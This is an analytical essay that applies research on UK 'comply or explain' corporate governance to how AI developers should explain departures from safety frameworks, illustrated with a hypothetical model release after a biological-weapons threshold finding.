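> On 2 March an outside evaluator concluded that Model A crosses the biological-weapons threshold in our safety framework. The framework requires us to add stronger filters and stricter user checks before we release such a model. We will depart from the framework by releasing Model A on 16 March without them. We believe the finding is mistaken. The evaluator relied mainly on written questions, which test book knowledge. Novices usually fail in the laboratory because they lack hands-on skill, and we do not think the model supplies it. We asked 40 novices to attempt a harmless procedure that requires similar skills, and 5 of the 20 who had the model's help succeeded, compared with 4 of the 20 who worked without it. Instead of adding the safeguards, we will have biologists review every conversation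 that our existing filter flags, within 24 hours. We will also keep the model's weights on our own servers so that we can withdraw access. If we are wrong, the model could help someone make a weapon, and we might find out too late to stop them. We will have results from a trial with 200 novices by 30 June, and will then either add the safeguards or explain why we still consider them unnecessary.

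| Criterion | Weak explanation | Strong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Context and background | Fails. It omits the threshold, the finding and the fact of a departure. | Meets it, with the threshold, the prescribed response and the dates. |
| Convincing rationale | Fails. A committee approved the release, for reasons unknown. | Meets it on its face, with a specific objection and a test result. |
| Risks and mitigating actions | Fails. "Existing safeguards" could be anything. | Meets it, but a review within 24 hours comes after the model has already helped. |
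| Whether and when it will comply | Fails. "Over time" commits the developer to nothing. | Partly meets it. There is a date for a decision but none for compliance. |
| Clear, persuasive wording | Easy to read, with no argument to assess. | Clear. It is persuasive until the reader asks why the release can't wait. |

The last point is serious. The developer has commissioned a trial to settle the question but plans to release the model three and a half months before the result, and it gives no reason for the hurry. A reader of the weak explanation could not raise this objection, because that explanation doesn't mention a trial. So the stronger text explains the decision better, though the decision still looks like a bad one.

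### What the corporate criteria leave out

The strong explanation could meet the FRC's standards and still mislead readers. A company that departs from the Code can just name the provision, because anyone can look it up, but readers of the developer's explanation have only its paraphrase of the finding. Suppose the evaluator had also reported that the model correctly diagnosed failed experiments from photographs. This is the kind of practical help the developer doubts its model can give, but the developer could leave that result out and still truthfully say that the evaluator "relied mainly on written questions". The developer should therefore quote the evaluator's conclusion, including how confident the evaluator is, and link to the fullest version of the report that is safe to publish.

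The corporate criteria require only a rationale, but the developer also needs evidence against the finding. Its 40-person trial is much weaker evidence than it looks, because each group had only 20 people. The success rates were 25 per cent with the model and 20 per cent without it, but the 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences compatible with the result) runs from about 21 percentage points worse with the model to 30 points better. The trial therefore can't rule out that the model more than doubles a novice's chance of success. Readers can work this out only if the developer publishes the size and method of its tests along with the headline result. It should also publish any results that support the evaluator's finding.

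The explanation should also state what result would change the developer's mind. The FRC makes a similar, though weaker, suggestion that companies with indefinite departures describe what might lead them to review those departures. But the developer here has promised only to look at the new trial, and it could interpret almost any result as support for its departure.

The exact wording of such a promise matters. If the developer promises to add the safeguards only if the trial shows that the model helps novices, a small or badly run trial will let it carry on as before. An inconclusive trial would instead require the safeguards if the developer had promised to add them unless the trial ruled out an increase of, say, 15 percentage points. With 100 people in each group and about 20 per cent succeeding unaided, the margin of error is around 11 points either way, so the model would pass only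 if the group using it did less than about 4 points better than the other group.

Secrecy is the other gap, because a developer's explanation could help someone make a weapon, which is not a risk when a company explains why its chair is staying on. The FRC accepts that some outcomes of board decisions are commercially sensitive, and it recorded that company representatives at the 2011 meetings worried about lawsuits if they described board reviews in detail. A developer may have good reason to withhold the test questions, the name of the pathogen or the prompts that got past the model's refusals, but it may also be tempted to treat an embarrassing result as a security matter. It should list what it has withheld by type, give the reason for each item, and identify who outside the company has read the material and whether they consider the public account fair. "We have shared details with the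 relevant authorities" is not enough, since the authorities may not have read them.

The developer could cover all of this, and the Commission's question about how it took the decision, by adding something like the following:

> The evaluator's conclusion reads: "Model A would substantially help a person with basic scientific training to produce a known pathogen. We hold this view with moderate confidence." Its report also describes two tests in which the model correctly diagnosed failed experiments from photographs. We do not yet have a good answer to those results. Our own trial was too small to rule out a large effect. We will add the safeguards by 14 July unless the 200-person trial rules out an increase of 15 percentage points or more in novices' success rate. For security reasons, we have withheld the test questions and the name of the pathogen. The evaluator and two government biologists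 have read this material and agree that our public account is fair, though the evaluator still disagrees with our decision. Our chief executive decided on 9 March to go ahead with the release, against the advice of our head of safety.

The additions make the case for release look considerably worse. On these facts, the developer should wait for the trial, and having to publish the additions might lead it to do so.

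## Judging explanations: what studies of quality and boilerplate found

Careful readers can disagree about whether an explanation is good, so researchers comparing hundreds of explanations sort them into categories fixed in advance. These categories reliably identify some faults, such as a missing reason, but are much worse at showing whether a stated reason justifies the departure.

### Turning an explanation into data

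The simplest scheme has three categories: no explanation, a general explanation and a specific one. Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, applied it to departures from eight provisions by 245 non-financial companies from the FTSE 350, the index of the 350 largest London-listed companies. They read annual reports from December 1998 to June 2004 and counted an explanation as specific only if it included something verifiable about the company's own circumstances.

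In 1998, Rentokil Initial said its directors had contracts longer than 12 months because the board believed this was in the company's best interests, a general explanation that any company could give. GlaxoSmithKline gave a specific explanation in 2002 for owing its executive directors 24 months' notice. It argued that one-year contracts would make its pay less competitive worldwide and leave its intellectual property less well protected.

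The researchers did not judge whether such reasons made business sense, which they admit makes their count of good explanations optimistic. Two years' notice is worth a lot of money to executives, so GlaxoSmithKline's explanation could be specific and true but also self-serving.

Shrives and Brennan (2015), in *A typology for exploring the quality of explanations for non-compliance*, scored explanations on seven characteristics: location, comprehensiveness, originality, length, complexity, specificity and attestation. They coded 438 explanations from 204 FTSE 350 companies in 2004/5 and 208 explanations from 125 companies in 2011/12, excluding investment trusts.

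A 1998 explanation from BBA shows how the scoring works. The company had no senior independent director, someone others can go to with concerns they would rather not raise with the chair. It wrote that three new non-executive directors had joined in the past 12 months, and "it is considered that the Board should be given time to settle" before deciding. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues quote this as a good explanation. The table applies the seven characteristics to the quoted words.

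| Characteristic | What the coder records | BBA's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Whether explanations come at the start, middle or end of the governance report, are scattered through it, or sit elsewhere | The coder has to look this up in the annual report |
| Comprehensiveness | Whether a full explanation appears together with the provision's number | Third of five categories, because it gives a reason but no number |
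| Originality | Overlap with other texts, according to plagiarism software | Repeats a phrase from the Code |
| Length | Six bands, with 100 to 199 words the best | 57 words, the fourth-best band |
| Complexity | A readability score and the share of passive sentences | Readability of about 40 ("difficult"), and at least one of two sentences is passive |
| Specificity | Specific, general or inadequate | Specific |
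| Attestation | Whether the auditor raised a concern | The coder has to look this up in the audit report |

The readability measure is the Flesch score, which falls as sentences and words get longer. Standard English scores 60 or more. BBA's explanation scores 40, well above the average of 23 that Shrives and Brennan found in 2004/5, so most explanations were harder to read than this one. They also count passive sentences, because a passive phrase such as "It is considered" lets a board avoid naming who took a decision.

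Originality is the least successful of the seven measures. Shrives and Brennan tested it only on 32 explanations for combining the roles of chair and chief executive. Twelve partly matched other companies' explanations, but the shared words came from the Code. Over a third matched student essays, apparently because students had quoted the explanations. Plagiarism software finds copied words, but a company can write an original explanation that is still boilerplate because it would fit any firm.

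Shrives and Brennan report each characteristic separately, without a total score. BBA does best on specificity, probably the most important characteristic. But none of the seven characteristics measures whether the reason is sound. Having three new colleagues does not obviously prevent a board from giving the role to a long-serving director, and BBA doesn't say when it will decide. An explanation can score well on them and still fall short of the FRC's five criteria.

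### Three counts of British explanations

Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found 1,576 departures in 10,288 observations, each covering one company, one provision and one year. Companies gave no explanation for 17 per cent of the departures. For most provisions, about six in ten departures had a general explanation and only two in ten a specific one. Companies without a senior independent director, however, gave specific reasons more than 40 per cent of the time. *Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010), the published version of the study, also reports frequent use of standard explanations.

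Shrives and Brennan's figures for 2004/5 look much better. They classed 45 per cent of explanations as specific, 25 per cent as general and 30 per cent as inadequate or missing.

In *Applying ‘Comply-or-Explain’*, Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts (2009) studied the 130 largest listed companies in London and the 130 largest in Frankfurt, using reports published in 2006. After excluding three companies, they had 708 departures from the codes. They drew their categories largely from the texts. Two researchers coded 50 passages separately, compared their results and agreed on a first set of categories. They revised the set after another hundred passages, then coded the rest.

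Some companies disclosed a departure without explaining it, and others described what they did instead without saying why. A third group gave what the researchers call an empty justification. The German company CeWe Color, for example, said it departed from one provision because it wanted to maintain its existing practice. The published article, *Applying the ‘comply-or-explain’ principle* (2013), covers 715 departures and has 12 categories. Shrives and Brennan group these categories into deficient explanations, explanations specific to the company's context, and principled objections to the provision itself.

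In the 2009 version, companies gave no reason for 15 per cent of British departures and an empty reason for 9 per cent. For another 17 per cent, they described the alternative but did not say why they chose it.

| Study | Period | Share of British departures or explanations without an adequate reason |
|---|---|---|
| Faure-Grimaud and colleagues | 1998–2004 | About 80% for most provisions |
| Shrives and Brennan | 2004/5 | 55% |
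| Seidl and colleagues | Reports published in 2006 | 24%, or 41% if a bare description of the alternative doesn't count as a reason |

British companies are unlikely to have improved that much in so short a time. The two studies used different samples and coding rules. Seidl and colleagues looked only at the very largest companies, which tend to explain themselves better, and accepted a general argument against the provision as a real reason. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues required a verifiable fact.

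Expert readers also disagree about individual explanations. The FRC praised one as "succinct", but Shrives and Brennan thought it limited and general and were disappointed by the praise. A claim that most explanations are poor, or that most are fine, therefore means little without the criteria used to judge them. Trends within a single study are more reliable than comparisons between studies.

The German results bear on how to word a rule for AI developers. German law required companies to disclose departures from the code but not to explain them, although the code itself recommended an explanation. Companies gave no reason for 39 per cent of German departures, compared with 15 per cent of British ones. OpenAI's blueprint similarly doesn't clearly ask developers for reasons.

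The wording of the law can't be the whole explanation, though. Under the same law, Germany's 30 largest companies left only 11 per cent of their departures unexplained, while the 50 smallest in the sample left 46 per cent unexplained. The German code was only four years old at the time, and many of the smaller companies had a dominant private owner who may not have needed a public explanation. A handful of heavily scrutinised AI developers would probably behave more like the largest companies.

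Principled objections were most common among the largest companies in both countries. British companies persistently ignored a rule that kept chairs off the committee setting executives' pay, and the Code eventually changed to let chairs serve on it. A developer makes a principled objection of this kind when it dismisses an evaluator's questions as a test of book knowledge. If several developers raise the same objection to one test, the evaluator should re-examine the test, whatever it decides about each model.

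### Whether explanations have improved

British explanations became better organised between 2004/5 and 2011/12. Shrives and Brennan found that the share of companies giving provision numbers alongside their descriptions rose from 36 to 58 per cent. More companies put explanations at the start of the governance report, and the average length rose from 74 to 87 words. The share of specific explanations fell from 45 to 40 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance.

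The overall figure combines opposite changes in two groups. Among the FTSE 100, the share of specific explanations rose from 39 to 51 per cent, though the numbers are so small that this could also be chance. Among the next 250 companies it fell from 47 to 35 per cent, which is unlikely to be chance. Companies had learned to label and place their explanations better, but on the whole they were not giving better reasons.

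Individual companies seldom rewrite their explanations. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found that most kept the same type of explanation until they switched to full compliance. FM magazine's *Corporate governance improves slowly in the UK, research shows* (2012) reports similar results from the accounting firm Grant Thornton, which reviewed 296 annual reports. Of 144 companies that did not fully comply, 72 per cent gave details of why, up from 68.7 per cent a year earlier. Seventy-three had also failed to comply the year before, and two-thirds of those left their explanations unchanged.

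Repeating last year's wording isn't always a fault. If a founder is still both chair and chief executive for the same reason as last year, the company doesn't need a new explanation. But a company that called its departure temporary should have something new to report after a year.

These habits make averages misleading. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found that the share of specific explanations rose after 2001 although individual companies were not improving, because those with poor explanations moved into compliance faster. For example, if ten companies depart from a provision and two explain it well, the share of good explanations is 20 per cent. If four of the other eight then comply, the share rises to 33 per cent, although no explanation has improved.

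The FRC's verdicts since 2020 are hard to interpret for the same reason, as far fewer companies in its samples declared departures in 2025 than in 2022. They are also mostly descriptive, unlike the count from before the FRC's 2021 guidance, which found four good explanations out of 74. The FRC's 2023 review found that many of the previous year's trends remained. According to FM magazine's *UK FRC*, a summary of that review, some companies did not explain their departures and said only when they would comply. Others used boilerplate that could not persuade a reader that the departure helped the company.

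By November 2025 the FRC was more positive. It found some explanations narrow and unclear and others highly transparent, and said that only a minority of the companies departing from Provision 21, on external board reviews, gave minimal detail. It highlighted a company that had kept an executive chair and cited the chair's unique experience and strategic value. Those reasons sound much like ones the FRC elsewhere calls vague, but the company also described the checks it had put on the chair's power, which may be why the FRC viewed its explanation more favourably.

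The 2025 review counts departures by provision but doesn't report how many of the explanations were good, so nobody can compare it with the four in 74. The FRC also had a reason to be encouraging, because it was worried about over-cautious companies. Explanations may well have improved since 2020, but the FRC's published verdicts don't establish that.

Other sources don't settle the question either. Grant Thornton's *Corporate Governance Review 2020* covered 281 FTSE 350 companies and found that three-fifths of those departing from the 2018 Code explained themselves in detail. That is lower than the 72 per cent that gave details in 2012, but the review covered the first year under a new edition of the Code, and "detailed" may be a stricter test than giving details.

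Complaints about companies' explanations have persisted. In May 2015 the FRC's chairman, Sir Win Bischoff, announced that the FRC would scrutinise them (Hinks, 2015, *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'*). Philip Shrives, who had been reading explanations since 2004, wrote in Board Agenda that some had improved after the FRC's discussion papers. But many of the problems he had raised with the FRC in 2009 remained, including missing reasons and provision numbers.

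Renaming the system doesn't seem to improve explanations. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues suggested calling it "apply or explain", so that shareholders would stop treating an explanation as second best. Ronoowah and Seetanah (2024), in *Governance disclosure quality and firm performance*, studied explanations in an emerging economy that made this change. Explanations scored lower on their index of informativeness in 2019, after the change. One year's fall proves little, but it doesn't support the idea that a new name makes companies write better explanations.

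### Good explanations and company performance

If poorly run companies give poor explanations, the quality of a company's explanations might predict its investment returns. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues tested this with two hypothetical portfolios. One held companies that complied or gave specific reasons for departing, and the other held companies that departed with a general explanation or none. The first returned 5 per cent more a year on average. The gap grew to more than 12 per cent when the researchers compared companies of similar size and with similar ratios of book value to market value.

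Companies that complied with the code did not do significantly better than those that departed from it, and companies that gave specific reasons for departing earned about as much as those that complied. On these figures, an investor would have learned more from how well a company explained a departure than from whether it departed.

A gap of 12 per cent a year is suspiciously large. It more than doubled when the researchers adjusted for risk, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the method. They did not adjust for momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well, although they expected differences in momentum to matter. Even a reliable gap would not show that writing better explanations improves a company's performance, because a capable board may both run the business well and write clearly.

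The supermarket chain Morrison shows that such a signal can come years before a company's shares underperform. For years it departed from six of the eight provisions with a weak explanation or none, and its shares kept pace with the market. They began to fall behind in July 2004, when the company issued its first profit warning after taking over a rival, Safeway. Over the following year they did nearly 40 per cent worse than the FTSE 100.

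*Essays in Corporate Finance* (Arcot, 2007), a later thesis on the same 245 companies, found that those departing from the code for genuine reasons outperformed all the others, including those that complied, and that mechanical compliance did not always bring better results. This was a stronger conclusion than that of the 2005 study, which found that companies giving specific explanations performed about as well as those that complied. The thesis includes statistical checks on whether governance came before performance and on how companies had selected themselves into each group. These checks can weaken other explanations for the result, but they can't rule them out as an experiment could.

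The link also depends on ownership. Arcot and Bruno (2018), in *Corporate Governance and Ownership*, found that companies with a dominant shareholder departed from standard practice more often but did not perform worse as a result. An owner with a large stake can watch the managers directly and may not need much explanation in the annual report.

Luo and Salterio (2014), in *Governance Quality in a “Comply or Explain” Governance Disclosure Regime*, scored boards against the Canadian code's 47 best practices to examine whether companies used the code's flexibility to adopt practices that suited them and added value. A link between a board's score and its company's value would not show which caused the other, because prosperous companies can more easily recruit good directors and pay for advice.

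Bakke, Field and colleagues (2026) studied share prices when Canada announced a comply-or-explain rule on women on boards. The companies most likely to be affected had positive abnormal returns, meaning their shares rose more than the market's movement would predict. This is better evidence of cause, because the companies did not choose when the announcement came. But the returns reflect what investors expected from the rule, and don't show whether a well-written explanation is worth more than a bad one.

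Grant Thornton says its 2019 research confirmed a correlation between the best-governed companies and long-term value, but this too is only a correlation, and it concerns governance in general. Roberts, Sanderson and colleagues (2020), in *The UK Corporate Governance Code Principle of ‘Comply or Explain’*, warn against treating visible compliance as a reliable sign of an effective board. On present evidence, a missing or generic explanation is reasonable cause for suspicion, but a good one is weak evidence that the decision behind it was sound.

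### Better reasons or better wording

Researchers and the FRC have seen explanations improve, possibly because guidance is gradually teaching companies to think harder about their departures and explain them honestly. Companies may instead be learning what a good explanation looks like and producing the expected features without changing how they decide. Shrives and Brennan's results fit the second interpretation better, because the easily copied features improved and specificity did not. But those results predate most of the FRC's guidance, so they can't show what it achieved.

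Both accounts predict rising scores, so scoring more explanations in the same way wouldn't settle the matter. Following the same company and the same departure over several years would remove the distortion from companies dropping out of the sample. Researchers could also look at qualities that the guidance doesn't mention, since companies that improve only on the published checklist are probably writing to satisfy it.

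The best evidence would come from comparing what companies wrote with what happened afterwards. The people who compiled the data for the 2005 study checked explanations for accuracy where they could and found some that were wrong. Promises to comply by a certain date are easier to check, because the company either complies by then or doesn't.

Grant Thornton's figures allow a rough test of whether companies that promise to comply later do so. In 2012, 51 per cent of the companies it reviewed complied fully, and 44 per cent of the rest said they would comply the next year. If they had all done so and nothing else had changed, full compliance would have reached about 73 per cent. Grant Thornton later reported 61 per cent for 2014 and 57 per cent for 2015, and the figure did not reach 72 per cent until 2018. Some companies may have kept their word while others stopped complying, and both the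 Code and the membership of the index changed, so the shortfall doesn't prove that anyone broke a promise. Checking each company's annual reports, which are public, would show which companies, if any, did.

An experiment would be better still. A regulator could send detailed guidance to a random half of the departing companies and wait a year before sending it to the rest. Readers who didn't know which companies had received it would then judge the explanations, and investigators would check whether each company had put its stated safeguards in place. If the guidance improved the wording but not the safeguards, the sceptical account would be right.

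### Marking a developer's explanation

The corporate scoring methods would miss much of what matters in the biological-weapons case. The weak explanation for releasing Model A has no passive sentences, so it gets full marks on that measure. The strong explanation is 209 words long, just over Shrives and Brennan's limit for the best length score, and the admissions about contrary evidence that make it more honest take it further over that limit. A marker should drop the length limit and give readability little weight.

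Specificity distinguishes the two explanations, but the strong one would have earned the top mark for specificity while relying on a trial too small to support its conclusion. Someone who understands both the biology and the statistics has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim.

Because the corporate studies disagree so much, at least two people should mark each explanation independently and publish how often they agree. They should give a separate mark for each criterion, since in a single total, clear writing and a well-placed summary could make up for a bad argument. A reader would learn far more from "complete, clearly written, evidence insufficient" than from "seven out of ten".

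For AI developers, attestation is worth keeping only if it comes from the evaluator, who has seen the evidence and may well disagree with the developer. Shrives and Brennan found no auditor in either period who raised a concern about a company's compliance with the Code. But auditors had to review only nine provisions and did not have to assess the explanations, so readers learned almost nothing from a clean report. A marker should record whether the evaluator thinks the developer's explanation describes the evaluator's finding fairly.

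Software can do some of this work. Shrives and Brennan used it to measure copying, readability and passive sentences. A language model could also sort explanations into specific and general ones, or compare every figure with the evaluator's report. But a developer could run the same model on its own drafts until one passed, and AI developers are better equipped to do that than retailers are. Automated marking is therefore safest for catching omissions and misquotations, which a developer can fix only by supplying the missing material or correcting the error.

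The mark should also be open to revision after publication. If the developer promised that biologists would review flagged conversations within 24 hours, someone should later check how many they reviewed in time. If it promised trial results by 30 June, the marker should record whether they appeared and whether the developer then did what it had said it would. A developer's record on earlier promises would help readers judge its next explanation, and the developer can't improve that record through good wording alone.

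Over time, a regulator could also use the marks to learn where a right to depart is worth having. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues compared the number of specific explanations for each provision with the number of unexplained departures. Where unexplained departures outnumbered specific explanations, as with the minimum share of non-executive directors, they thought little would be lost by making the provision compulsory. A regulator could keep the same tally for each type of threshold finding. But with only a few developers and perhaps a few dozen findings a year, it would need several years of results before it could rely on the tally, and it should not leave the most dangerous thresholds open to departure in the meantime.

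## Relying on investors to act on poor explanations

The Listing Rules leave shareholders to judge a company's reasons, so a bad explanation has consequences only if shareholders read it, care about it and have enough votes to put pressure on the board.

### From a weak explanation to a vote

Suppose a fund manager who owns Marks & Spencer shares reads the next annual report and finds the case for keeping Archie Norman unconvincing. She can ask to meet someone from the company, perhaps its senior independent director. If she is still unhappy, she can vote against Norman's re-election, or against the directors who recommended extending his term. She can also sell her shares, unless she runs an index fund, which has to hold the companies in its index.

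A director needs only a simple majority, so Norman would stay if 30 per cent of the votes went against him. But the result would exceed the 20 per cent threshold in Provision 4. M&S should then announce how it will find out why shareholders opposed him, publish an update within six months and describe the board's response in the next annual report. The threshold applies to votes cast, so if holders of 70 per cent of the shares vote, opposition from 14 per cent of all shares is enough to reach it.

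Boards can also depart from Provision 4, so a board could in theory ignore a heavy vote against its recommendation and explain why. Shareholders also have powers under company law, including the right to remove directors and vote on executive pay (Cheffins and Reddy, 2022, *Thirty Years and Done*). In quoted companies, they have a binding vote on pay policy every three years and an advisory vote on the pay report every year.

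The UK government's *Modernising Corporate Reporting to support long-term economic growth* (2026) proposes abolishing the advisory vote because shareholders already vote on pay policy. It also proposes dropping the legal requirement for companies to report how they are addressing significant dissent over pay. The government would rely instead on the Code, which would let companies depart from the requirement if they explained why. The consultation closed on 30 November 2026, and the government aims to publish the outcome within six months.

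### The end of the public register

From 2017 until October 2025, the Investment Association, the trade body for British fund managers, kept a public register of companies in the FTSE All-Share index where more than 20 per cent of votes had gone against a resolution. According to the pensions magazine IPE, the government of the day asked for the register because of public anger over executive pay. Large minorities of shareholders were opposing pay reports and policies at the time, but defeats were rare.

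The register also made repeat cases easy to find. Sheen reports in *IA warns 32 FTSE All-Share 'worst offenders' of shareholder revolts* that 32 companies met heavy opposition to the same resolutions in both 2017 and 2018. The Investment Association wrote to them because it thought they had not responded sufficiently. Some may have consulted their shareholders and reasonably decided not to change, but the register made it possible to identify these companies and ask them.

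McDougall (2025) announced in *Regulation Action Plan* on 21 October that the government would have the Public Register discontinued because it duplicated the Code's requirements. The Investment Association confirmed the same day that updates would stop, and said the register had achieved its purpose (*Comment on the discontinuation of the Public Register*, 2025).

The duplication was only partial. Each company should still publish its own response to a heavy vote, but finding repeat cases now means searching hundreds of companies' announcements. IPE reports that the Capital Markets Industry Taskforce, a group led by the head of the London Stock Exchange, lobbied against the register, called the 20 per cent threshold "arbitrary and distorting" and wanted to scrap the related reporting.

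### What investors and their advisers promise

The FRC has a separate code for investors, the UK Stewardship Code, which it first published in 2010 and followed with new editions in 2012, 2020 and 2026 (FRC, *Stewardship*). Signing is voluntary, but fund managers, pension funds and their advisers who sign must report on how they oversee their investments. In June 2025 the FRC (2025) counted nearly 300 signatories, representing about £50 trillion in assets.

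Under the FRC's *The UK Stewardship Code 2026* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, investors that manage assets directly should report on how they engage with companies and use their votes. They should also consider how effectively companies apply the Corporate Governance Code. But signatories choose their own examples, so one could describe three productive meetings with boards and omit 200 explanations that its staff never opened. The FRC assesses these reports and can remove signatories, but because 2026 is a transition year, it has promised not to remove existing signatories after their 2026 applications.

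The new edition also narrows the definition of stewardship. The 2020 edition (FRC, *UK Stewardship Code*, 2019) referred to benefits for "the economy, the environment and society". The 2026 definition refers only to long-term value for clients and beneficiaries, a change that the proxy adviser Minerva Analytics criticised. Investors should still take account of risks to the whole market. The narrower wording makes little difference to a dispute about a retailer's chair, but it matters more if a company's decision endangers people who have no money in the fund.

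Investors with thousands of holdings often buy voting recommendations from proxy advisers. ISS, one of the largest, says in *The FRC’s Annual Review of UK Corporate Governance Reporting* (2024) that it starts from written voting guidelines but accepts that companies can have good reasons to depart from them. It says it often bases its recommendation on how cogent the company's explanation is, but it gives no figures for how often a good explanation changes its advice.

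ISS notes that some companies told the FRC they feared shareholders would vote against them if they departed from the code and explained why. In its March 2026 guidance, the FRC encouraged shareholders and proxy advisers to treat departures positively in their voting policies.

### Why a small shareholder rarely checks

In the FRC's 2012 book of essays, Michelle Edkins of the fund manager BlackRock wrote that her corporate governance team had 20 people and that BlackRock invested in 12,000 companies. With 600 companies each and 1,800 working hours a year, team members could spend three hours a year on each company, including meetings and votes. BlackRock concentrated on its largest holdings, and its chief executive wrote to 600 companies that year asking them to talk to the team before their annual meetings.

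A fund manager might lose money by hiring more people to check explanations, even if the checks would benefit its clients. In an invented example, a fund owns 0.5 per cent of a company worth £2 billion. Checking the company's explanation properly takes two days and costs £1,500. The check has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a change that raises the company's value by 1 per cent, or £20 million.

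The expected gain is £1 million for all shareholders together and £5,000 for the fund's clients, so the check is worth making. But if the manager charges 0.1 per cent a year on the assets it manages, its income rises by only £5 a year. Rival funds that did nothing get the same percentage gain on their shares.

Let s be a fund's share of a company, p the chance that checking the company's explanation changes something, G the resulting gain in the company's value and c the cost of checking. The fund's clients benefit if s × p × G is greater than c. A manager that charges a fraction f of assets recovers the cost in the first year only if f × s × p × G is greater than c. Since f is tiny, many checks that would help clients would lose the manager money. A proxy adviser can spread the cost over many clients, but it has to form a view on thousands of companies, mostly in the few months when they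 hold their annual meetings.

Shrives and Brennan, writing in Board Agenda, cite research that shareholders have limited capacity to monitor companies and stay apathetic even when explanations are inadequate. They conclude that the FRC should set up a body to oversee explanations. But some investors who seem apathetic may be pressing companies in private. Edkins wrote that BlackRock raised its concerns with companies only in private, so an outsider could not tell whether it had objected to a weak explanation or ignored it.

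### Whether good returns buy tolerance

MacNeil and Li (2006), in *“Comply or Explain”: market discipline and non-compliance with the Combined Code*, examined the explanations and share prices of FTSE 100 companies with an established record of departing from the Code. They found a "prima facie link" between share-price performance and investors' tolerance of departures. Investors appeared to look at returns instead of doing the harder work of comparing a company's arrangements with the Code's. The supermarket chain Morrison fits this pattern, since it explained its departures badly for years while its shares kept pace with the market.

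The sample may exaggerate investors' tolerance. If shareholders had pushed a company into complying after a year or two, it would not have built up a record of departures, so it would not have been in the study.

Later research on returns gives mixed results. *The UK Code of Corporate Governance*, a 2008 Cranfield research paper, followed FTSE 350 companies from 2000 to 2003 and found that those complying more fully had higher shareholder returns. Its statistical tests suggested that compliance affected returns rather than the reverse. But Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, whose data covered the same years, found no significant difference between companies that complied and those that departed. Cheffins and Reddy also cite a 2018 study in which stronger boards did better on some measures of performance but the stock market did not react.

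A study by the Association of British Insurers, whose members were large shareholders, seems to show a stronger link. Of the 14 companies that had received more than one of the association's most serious governance warnings in three years, 11 had done worse than the rest of their sector, according to Management-Issues' *Non-execs have key role in boosting share price*. But the sample is very small, and poor returns could have led to the warnings. If investors ignore governance while returns are good, as MacNeil and Li suggest, they will find most of their problems at companies that are already struggling.

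These studies compare governance with returns and don't examine how shareholders voted after reading individual explanations. A better test would compare companies with the same departure from the code and similar returns, to see whether those with weaker explanations received more votes against their directors. If they didn't, the explanations probably weren't influencing the vote.

### Pressure to comply whatever the reason

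Investors can also be too strict. In the FRC's essays, the financial columnist Anthony Hilton wrote that markets lost patience with companies that departed from the code for more than two or three reporting periods. Another contributor, David Mayhew, thought the stigma of explaining left companies with almost no choice but to comply. He complained that boards spent weeks or even months considering whether they could risk being seen to depart.

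This and MacNeil and Li's finding can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. An investor with three hours per company needs a shortcut, such as leaving a company alone while its shares are doing well or opposing any departure that lasts too long. Neither shortcut requires reading the explanation.

Cheffins and Reddy want to abolish the Code, partly because they think investors have made it almost compulsory. They cite a 2019 report in which 73 per cent of FTSE 350 companies complied with every provision and 95 per cent with all but one or two. They argue that shareholders expect compliance regardless of a company's circumstances, so companies adopt arrangements that suit them badly. Cadbury's committee had already urged institutional investors to use their influence to make companies comply.

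High compliance may instead mean that the recommendations are good. Cheffins and Reddy give some evidence for this, although they use it to argue that the Code is unnecessary. In the mid-2000s, companies on AIM, London's junior market, did not have to report against the Code, but on average 45 per cent of their directors were independent, not far below the half that the Code recommended for larger listed companies. By the late 2000s, most AIM companies also had separate people as chair and chief executive. Investors may have expected these arrangements, but many boards evidently found them useful without a duty to explain.

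Research on the Netherlands, which has a similar code, supports the box-ticking view. In *Uniformity as Response to Soft Law* (2011), Reggy Hooghiemstra and Hans van Ees found that Dutch listed companies tended to depart from the same recommendations and give similar reasons. If each company were fitting its governance to its own needs, their departures and reasons should have varied more. Such uniformity can arise because companies of similar size often have similar problems, but it can also arise because companies copy what investors have already accepted.

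### Why fewer companies declared departures

The number of companies declaring departures in the FRC's yearly samples fell from 73 in the 2022 review to 25 in the 2025 review, which at first looks like strong evidence of pressure. Most of the fall came in a single year, when the number dropped from 63 to 28, a change too large to be chance.

Much of the fall concerns Provision 38, which recommends that executives' pension contributions match those available to the rest of the workforce. When the 2018 edition of the Code introduced this provision, many companies had executive contracts that they could not change at once. As Cheffins and Reddy note, the FRC said in 2020 that it expected full compliance "as soon as possible". According to the FRC, only three companies were still explaining a departure from the provision by the 2025 review. ISS reports that the FRC attributed the fall in its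 2024 review mainly to pensions.

At least 22 of the 25 companies in the 2025 review must therefore have departed from the code on something other than pensions. The headline counts don't include the equivalent number for 2022, so we can't calculate exactly how much of the fall was due to pensions. If that number was also 22, pensions would account for the entire fall of 48 companies. If it was 40, pensions would account for 30, and the other 18 would need another explanation.

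Departures from some other provisions were rising by 2025. The FRC found that the number of companies departing from Provision 24, on audit committees, had risen notably to nine, mostly because of temporary gaps after board changes. Departures over external board reviews and long-serving chairs also rose. These small numbers from one year don't prove much, but they don't fit a general rush to comply.

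The change in pensions is also hard to dismiss as box-ticking, because the companies stopped giving executives higher pension rates than their staff. The FRC and investors pressed them to do it, but steady pressure to comply with a provision like this does little harm, because few companies are so unusual that their chief executive needs a higher rate than everyone else.

Elsewhere the evidence for box-ticking is stronger. Grant Thornton's *Corporate Governance Review 2025* (2025) reports that 69 per cent of companies claimed full compliance, up from 65 per cent a year earlier, and the FRC has found that some companies' claims of full compliance were false. The number of companies declaring a departure then rose to 39 in the FRC's 2026 review, the first under the 2024 edition of the Code. That increase was larger than chance would usually produce. The FRC published its more welcoming guidance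 only in March 2026, probably too late to influence many of the reports in the sample.

### Who has the votes at AI developers

Far more people would read an AI developer's explanation than the average governance statement. There are only a few leading developers, and journalists, researchers and rival companies would examine any decision to release a model against an evaluator's advice. However, few of these readers could vote as shareholders.

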